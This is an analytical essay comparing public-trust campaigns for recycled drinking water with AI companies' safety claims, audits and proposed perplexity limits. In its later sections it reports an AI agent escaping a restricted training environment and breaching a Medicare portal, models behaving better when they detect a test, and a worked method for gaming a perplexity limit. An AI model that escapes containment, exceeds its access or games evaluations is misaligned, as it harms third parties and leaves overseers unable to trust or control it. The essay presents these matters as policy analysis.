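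The name "NEWater" seems to have become popular because of Singapore's campaign, though writers often credit the brand for the campaign's success. Ellis and colleagues cite NEWater as a success for positive language, but the name came only twelfth in their own ratings. That does not make it a bad name in Singapore, where people had seen it on 1.5 million free bottles. Ellis and colleagues also say that NEWater supplies about 40% of Singapore's water, but most of it goes to factories and cooling systems through separate pipes. According to EPA, only a small percentage goes into reservoirs, with more in dry seasons.

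Officials also renamed wastewater "used water" and sewage works "water reclamation plants". According to New Water Resources' *NEWater*, a presentation by people who helped to plan the visitor centre, the term "treated wastewater" was dropped because it produced stigma. "Used water" is accurate and easy to understand, but it could also describe water that never contained sewage, such as water used to wash lettuce.

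The visitor centre's planners called it "message-driven". They drew on the psychologist Paul Slovic's research on risk and stigma, and gave each of six areas a message to convey. Visitors entered the treatment area through an imitation vault door. At one display they could choose a water sample and see recorded pictures of what was living in it. The pictures for NEWater showed no organisms, and would have shown none even if the membranes had been leaking that day.

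The planners write that the centre changed minds without telling visitors what to believe, but one of its messages was that NEWater is "reliably pure". The centre opened in February 2003, four months after the poll in which 98% of people accepted the water, so it cannot have caused that result. It may have kept support high afterwards.

Nobody can separate the effects of the rest of the programme, because the government used nearly everything at once and did not publish a comparable poll from before the campaign. The timing and content still give some indication of what each part could have done:

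| Part of the programme | What it may have contributed to acceptance | Would it probably have looked different if the water were unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The names | Drew attention away from sewage | No |
| Two years of tests | Gave officials and journalists results to cite | Yes, if officials would have published bad ones |
| Expert panel | Endorsed the water before the main campaign | Yes, though it had also advised on the study |
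| Free bottles and the toast | Made the water familiar | Hardly |
| Mixing in reservoirs | Made the idea less unpleasant | Hardly |
| Visitor centre | Nothing before the poll, perhaps something later | Hardly |
| Friendly newspapers | Kept doubts from spreading | Only if editors were free to report a failure |

Goh's decision to drink the water was weak evidence that it was safe, since a prime minister would be unlikely to drink something he thought would make him ill. But he relied on the same experts as everyone else, and drinking one bottle could not show whether the water contained a chemical that causes harm over decades.

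Factories' use of NEWater was better evidence about its salt content. Computer chip makers need extremely pure water, and Goh said seven chip plants were using NEWater and were pleased with it. Chip makers would probably notice if the salt content rose, but they have little reason to look for viruses.

Singaporeans also had a political reason to accept the water. Singapore imported much of its supply from Malaysia under agreements that would expire in 2011 and 2061. Goh said the country faced no shortage, but that with NEWater and desalination it would not need to renew the first agreement. He also expected NEWater to be cheaper than desalinated water. A Singaporean could therefore support the plan to make the country more independent, without having to judge the treatment technology. Lee and Tan (2016), in *Singapore's experience with reclaimed water*, credit political will and good governance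 as well as public engagement.

### The Straits Times

Opponents of water reuse had far fewer opportunities to fight it in Singapore than in San Diego. *Water demand management in Singapore* (Tortajada and Joshi, 2013) describes a one-party system that has lasted since 1959 and let the government plan far ahead. A close election made reuse a campaign issue in California, but that could not happen in Singapore.

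The press also supported the government. *Communications on Technological Innovations* (2019) compares newspaper coverage in three places from 2000 to 2018. It found that the *Straits Times*, Singapore's leading newspaper, presented the technology positively "without discernible exceptions". Its articles called the water clean and the membranes incredible. The *Courier-Mail* in Queensland wrote more about sewage and cost, and reported that tests of the recycled water had found traces of cadmium, paracetamol and insecticide.

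The researchers, one of them at a public policy school in Singapore, believe that such differences strongly influenced public opinion. They may be right, but newspapers also respond to their readers' views, and a comparison of three places cannot show whether the coverage or the opinion came first. Hostile coverage is also not necessarily informative. Circle of Blue describes a study of Australia's seven most widely read newspapers, which found that only 14% of news items about water gave scientific evidence for their claims.

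The more serious criticism is that Singapore's newspapers were not free to be hostile. Woodier (2006), in *Securing Singapore/Managing Perceptions*, describes a "pliant media" that the ruling party controlled through laws and ownership. Woodier was writing about Singapore's image after the terrorist attacks of 2001, but the same newspapers covered NEWater. According to the Reuters Institute, a non-profit trust with state support now publishes the *Straits Times*, and the state owns the main broadcaster. Chew and Tandoc report that 75% of people surveyed trust the *Straits Times*, though Singapore ranks 123rd of 180 countries for press freedom.

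State influence makes favourable coverage less useful to a reader, though it does not show that anyone hid a problem with the water. Suppose a free newspaper would report 80% of serious faults at a treatment plant and a controlled one would report 10%. If readers initially think there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, a year without a report of one should lower that to about 2% if the newspaper is free, but only to about 9% if it is controlled.

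Singapore does have better evidence of NEWater's safety than the toast and the headlines. IWA's *City Stories Singapore* reports that NEWater has passed more than 150,000 tests and that an outside panel, including toxicologists and microbiologists, audits it twice a year. Residents have also drunk it for over 20 years, though in small amounts. These are good reasons to think the water is safe, but they would be stronger if a panel member who found a fault could count on a newspaper to report it.

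### In defence of branding

A utility that renames its water can reply that its opponents have already renamed it. "Toilet to tap" is a brand name too, and it leaves out every treatment step. If a slogan makes people think the water is dirtier than it is, a more neutral name could bring their beliefs closer to the test results. McClaran's experiment gives this argument some support, because even a dull word like "reclaimed" made people suspect harmful ingredients.

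Ellis and colleagues cite the meat industry as a warning. Producers gave one beef product a technical name, "lean finely textured beef", and did not market it to the public. In 2012 news reports called it "pink slime", and its price fell by 42% between March and April. The product might have had a fairer hearing if producers had explained it earlier, under a name people could understand. The researchers want utilities to present recycled water more favourably and do not advise them to hide its source, but a favourable name can conflict with being open about the source. In their ratings, adding the word "recycled" made "Advanced Purified Water" less popular.

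This defence justifies replacing an unfair name, but not treating the new name as evidence that the plant works. People still need to find out whether it does, even after they have stopped thinking about toilets.

A name can be evidence about a product if sellers must meet a standard to use it and can lose the right to it. The name "canola," another of the researchers' examples, refers to oil from rapeseed that Canadian plant breeders developed to contain much less erucic acid, a fat that had raised health concerns. Food rules now limit how much erucic acid canola oil may contain. Similarly, American bottlers may label water "purified" only if they use distillation, reverse osmosis or a similar process and the water meets a purity standard. If inspectors enforce such rules, buyers can infer from the name that the product met a standard, which they can't infer from a picture of a glacier.

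A name misleads when it gives people a false belief that could change their decision. "Pure" is risky because some people will think it means nothing is left in the water, and "all natural" is worse. "Groundwater Replenishment System" is literally true, but it would also mislead if most residents thought it meant collecting rainwater. A utility could find out by asking people what they think a name means before asking whether they like it. Orange County's survey asked residents the second question and could have asked the first for the same cost.

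### "Safe" AI and safety seals

AI companies also choose reassuring names. Anthropic calls its safety framework the "Responsible Scaling Policy", and in 2024 researchers founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Such names reflect what the founders or managers say they care about. But a company can call itself safe before it has built anything, and Anthropic could weaken its policy without renaming it.

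"Safe" also covers too many kinds of harm to be useful on its own. Customers would learn more from a narrower, testable claim, such as how often a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1,000 conversations with people posing as teenagers in distress.

A seal from an outside body could be better than a name, but only if the body refuses some applicants. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal sold by the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less. The likely explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled.

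Studies of AI seals have had mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), and found that labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski and colleagues, in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. Participants most wanted a seal showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind least.

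These studies measured whether a seal increases trust, not whether that trust is warranted. To test for warranted trust as Jacovi and colleagues suggest, researchers could let four groups use an AI system: a good one with a seal, a good one without, a bad one with a seal and a bad one without. If the seal raised trust in the bad system as much as in the good one, people would be responding to the symbol alone. Seals could still be useful in that case, because a careful issuer would refuse to put one on the bad system. But people's safety would depend entirely on the issuer, since they would not notice a mistake themselves.

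### Safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", to mean presenting something as progress on AI safety when it is not. The best-known study is *Safetywashing* (2024) by Ren, Basart and colleagues, who examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, used to measure AI safety. They combined each model's scores on tests of general ability into one figure, then checked how closely safety scores followed that figure across many models.

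Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores closely tracked models' general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger, more capable model, see its score rise on a test with "safety" in the description, and announce that the model was safer without having done any separate safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on qualities that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

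Despite this finding, some of these scores are still meaningful. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicine doses, its users are safer in that respect. But the same model may also know more about making weapons, and a single safety score cannot show both changes. In the study, the more capable models did worse on a test that treats dangerous knowledge as a hazard.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond safety tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were presented as measuring abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were missing or disputed. A benchmark's name can therefore mislead in the same way as a water brand. A reader who sees a high score for "harmlessness" should look at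 the test questions before deciding what the score means.

### Suing over the word "safe"

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

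OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. These protections may be the best available and still be inadequate, because every product in the industry could be unsafe for children.

The states' allegations have not been proven, and terrible individual cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes harm. With more than a billion people using AI, some tragedies would involve users of even a very safe chatbot. A court would learn more from what OpenAI told parents, what its own tests and complaints showed at the time, and how often the chatbot failed in conversations with children.

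An earlier case involved a much more precise claim. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company that sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general could check such a specific figure, and alleged after an investigation that it was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in September 2024, agreeing to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

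Suits like these could make the word "safe" more informative. If companies with dangerous products expect to pay heavily for using it, they will use it less often than companies with safe ones. But American courts usually allow vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take as fact, so companies might switch to words such as "responsible". The states could discourage this by asking for a settlement that requires OpenAI to regularly publish independently measured failure rates for conversations with children, whatever words it uses in its advertising.

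## Where AI differs from water

Orange County's water district published its test results, showed people round its plant and gave its project a better name, and its plant has run since 2008 without organised opposition. An AI developer might want to copy this. The argument for doing so has six premises:

1. The product is safe, and the public underrates its safety.
2. Experts agree on the hazards and on limits that a laboratory can check.
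3. People get the same product that the testers examined.
4. The operator answers to the people who use the product.
5. The operator can contain a failure.
6. The public can refuse the product.

If the first premise is false, persuading people is wrong even if it works. If the second or third is false, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety. If any of the last three is false, people suffer more when an assurance is wrong. The six premises did not all hold for every water scheme. Brisbane's government, for example, cancelled the vote it had promised.

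### Safety is the open question

Most utilities believed that their water was safe and that the public had yet to realise it. When Orange County residents doubted the treatment, the water district tried harder to convince them. It could at least point to a record going back to 1976 and water that met legal limits.

AI developers also have a reason to win people over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI, especially those of young adults, had become less favourable after improving for two years. But the leading developers do not claim to have settled whether their technology is safe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, cites "our uncertainties about alignment", meaning doubts about whether models will do what people intend. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations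 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements do not show that today's chatbots are dangerous. Amodei's figure is a guess about the future of AI in general, and companies list remote risks in documents for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a utility whose manager saw a one-in-four chance of disaster should not run a campaign to reassure the public. A developer that copied Orange County's outreach would be assuming that its AI is safe, which its tests are supposed to determine.

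People may well overrate the danger of some uses of AI, though. A developer can correct a mistaken fear about one use with evidence about that use, just as a utility can answer a question about NDMA with a measurement. Nobody can do this yet for the largest risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Nobody has measured that risk, so there is no way to tell whether 73% is too many.

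Unlike a campaign that treats falling opposition as success, independent testing and the disclosure of failures could each reveal that a product is unsafe, so both are still worth copying.

### No agreed limits

California's action level for NDMA is based on an estimate of harm, and a competent laboratory can check a sample against it. AI has no accepted limit of this kind, and each developer picks its own thresholds.

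AI tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A limit on NDMA, by contrast, remains useful however clean the water gets.

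In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI models. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. If it always gave the correct piece a one-in-four chance, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understood their models and could monitor them better. They would also check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

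GPT-3.5's log perplexity on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that these scores have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Because the code is private, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements or compare them directly with other companies' scores.

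Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

Even with those gaps filled, a perplexity limit would not serve the same purpose as a water limit, because nobody can estimate how many people a model with a log-perplexity of 0.75 would hurt. Officials could estimate how many cancers 20 nanograms of NDMA would cause.

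### Gaming the measure

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and feedback on its attempts changes how it behaves. Perplexity covers only pretraining, so Kaplan objects that it misses later progress. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

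| Model | Pretraining score | Overall ability, as Anthropic scores it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure by changing the training to worsen a model's score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

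A milder trick would be enough to get round a limit. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. Its developer then trains it so that, for one piece of text in every hundred, it gives the correct piece a chance of only one in 100 million. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the new score is

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 18.4 ≈ 0.98

That is almost as bad as GPT-3.5's score, although the model predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

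Kaplan still worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and either company might prefer a limit that its rival would reach first. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share the concern about gaming but still support the proposal. They expect that people would notice blatant gaming and improve the rule if a reasonable third party ran it. Auditors would read the training code and data, and might briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues concede that some changes would be hard to classify, because a company may have a good reason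 to train its models differently.

They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit lapsed, a company could use all of them at once.

Kaplan would also keep perplexity, while tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on computing power would not be an easy substitute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A limit at that level would have missed them, including some that advanced the state of the art.

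A perplexity limit could help flag new models that need a closer look, much as water engineers use crude measures such as total organic carbon to detect problems. However, a company close to its limit has an incentive to evade the measurement, which contaminants in sewage do not. AI limits would therefore depend more heavily on independent auditors, who would need far more access than a laboratory needs to test a water sample.

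### Models change within months

San Diego tested its small plant for 12 months and then built a large one that uses the same main steps. AI developers rarely go that long without building a new model. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 a year earlier. At the recent rate, it would fall as much during a 12-month trial as it would have in about seven years at the earlier rate. Anthropic's published scores include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. If an auditor had spent that autumn examining the August model, Anthropic would have had two newer models by the time the audit ended.

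Customers also put AI systems to new uses after testing. They can connect a tested chatbot to an email account or a payment system, where a mistake that was harmless in conversation can cost money. And a model may detect a test and behave better during it, which a water treatment membrane can't do.

Software is in one respect easier to check than a treatment plant, because copies of a model are identical and do not wear out, whereas membranes age. A tester could record a digital fingerprint of the model and later confirm that the company was still using the same one. But companies often change the model's instructions, safeguards and tools, and the fingerprint would not detect those changes.

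California's rule for direct reuse credits a treatment step only while instruments show that it is working. This suggests a better approach for AI auditors, who could credit a safeguard only for the version and uses they had tested, and keep checking after release.

Anthropic has a plan that might make such checks possible. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. They might notice a change that a yearly audit would miss, but Anthropic would presumably choose the evaluators.

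### Competition

Orange County's water district does not compete for customers, and local voters elect most of its directors. If it delays a plant by six months to repeat a test, it will not lose customers to a rival.

AI companies have more to lose by waiting than water utilities do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Publishing its perplexity scores also gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, as Pachocki acknowledges in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for accepting these disadvantages, but people cannot count on every company to do the same, or on OpenAI to do it again when a rival is ahead.

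OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A dissatisfied user can switch chatbots in minutes, but a family that dislikes its tap water can only buy bottled water or move, because the utility is a monopoly. A monopoly can also ignore its customers, as Milwaukee's utility did when hundreds of them called about the water.

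Competition rewards companies for fixing faults that their customers notice, but much less for fixing faults that hurt other people. Australians whose records were behind the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent breached could not punish the company by cancelling their subscriptions, because they had none.

Competition could also supply motivated testers. Under Pachocki's proposal, AI companies would check one another's safety claims, and a company might want to find a fault in a rival's model, as Miller would have wanted to find a virus in the San Gabriel Valley's water. A clean report from a rival would therefore be good evidence. But the same few companies would test one another repeatedly, and each might go easy on the others in the hope of similar treatment, or because they would all suffer if the public turned against AI, so testers with no model to sell should repeat some of the checks.

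Orange County residents who don't believe their water district's tests can vote out its directors. People who doubt an AI developer's tests have no such vote, so they have a greater need for a tester the developer doesn't control.

### Shutting the valve

A direct reuse plant in California must automatically stop supplying water if its removal of microbes drops too far. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also cut off the supply, for every user at once. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 when the government forced it to. In this respect, some AI systems are easier to contain than a city's water, which may reach thousands of homes before anyone shuts the valve.

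This works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal the weights of others. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall those copies or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

Even a company that can switch off its model has to know when to do it. The groups suing the five AI companies allege that OpenAI took days to discover its agents' escape in July. These groups are not neutral, but OpenAI has itself published incidents that it discovered months late. Orange County's water district has months to discover a fault before anyone drinks the water, whereas AI agents that reach the internet can do harm immediately.

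Publishing the weights does help independent testing, because outsiders can examine the model's inner workings without the developer's permission. The developer also can't punish them for a critical report by cutting off their access. But if they find a dangerous ability after the weights are out, they can only warn people.

Bad water would have been hard to remove from the aquifer, and Perth's regulators agreed on the limits before the trial began. Developers who intend to publish a model's weights should also have outsiders test it first, with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Releasing the model in stages would offer no protection once people could download it.

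### The power to refuse

In July 2006, 62% of Toowoomba's voters rejected recycled water, and the city did not introduce it. AI companies continued development after a September 2026 poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. A quarter of adults thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points.

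Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People can refuse to use a chatbot more easily than they can refuse to use tap water. But refusing won't protect them from a hacker who uses AI, and they may have no say over whether their employer or hospital uses it.

Voters can elect politicians who promise to regulate AI, but an American election settles many issues at once, whereas Toowoomba's residents voted on a single scheme. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, stress the need for regulation. Yet in the September poll only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

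On 12 November four groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The groups cite recent incidents and the companies' own warnings, and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products as inevitable.

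The comparison with other industries is somewhat persuasive. A water utility that publicly doubted whether it could control its plant would struggle to get a permit. But an order against five companies would leave others free to continue and would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. A judge may also hesitate to decide the future of a whole industry under a general law on business practices.

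Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. It also wants any rules to apply to the whole industry. Florida's request is closer to how a state regulates a treatment plant, because OpenAI could still develop new models under outside oversight. Without such an order, OpenAI can decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

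Neither case would give the public a vote. The groups suing in San Francisco may speak for many people, but nobody elected them, and the judge has to follow the law regardless of public opinion.

### Who should test AI

Most Americans want outsiders to test AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a June poll, reports that 89% supported independent review before release and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards.

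Support for evaluating AI before release crosses party lines. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want the White House to safety test AI* found that 79% of Kamala Harris voters backed a proposal from the Trump White House to do this, while 5% opposed it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies people wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but its ranking is consistent with Gallup's results.

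Support may be weaker than some of these majorities suggest. Respondents could favour a safety check without giving anything up, and they had heard no campaign about delays or lost jobs. In Queensland, a state agency once reported 80% support for recycled water, but ministers still cancelled the vote. Gallup's question is more revealing because it let people compare possible testers, and independent experts led the companies by 35 points. Toowoomba's residents similarly asked for a scientist with no funding from the company building the plant.

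The polls don't establish what counts as "independent". Many people might not call an evaluator independent if the developer had chosen and paid them. Popularity also doesn't make an expert competent to find faults in a model, so these results are better evidence of what the public would consider fair than of which tests deserve trust.

Toowoomba's voters could stop the water reuse scheme themselves if they didn't like what they read about it. People who read an unfavorable report on an AI model usually can't stop its release, so the report will protect them only if someone with the power to delay the release is required to act on it.
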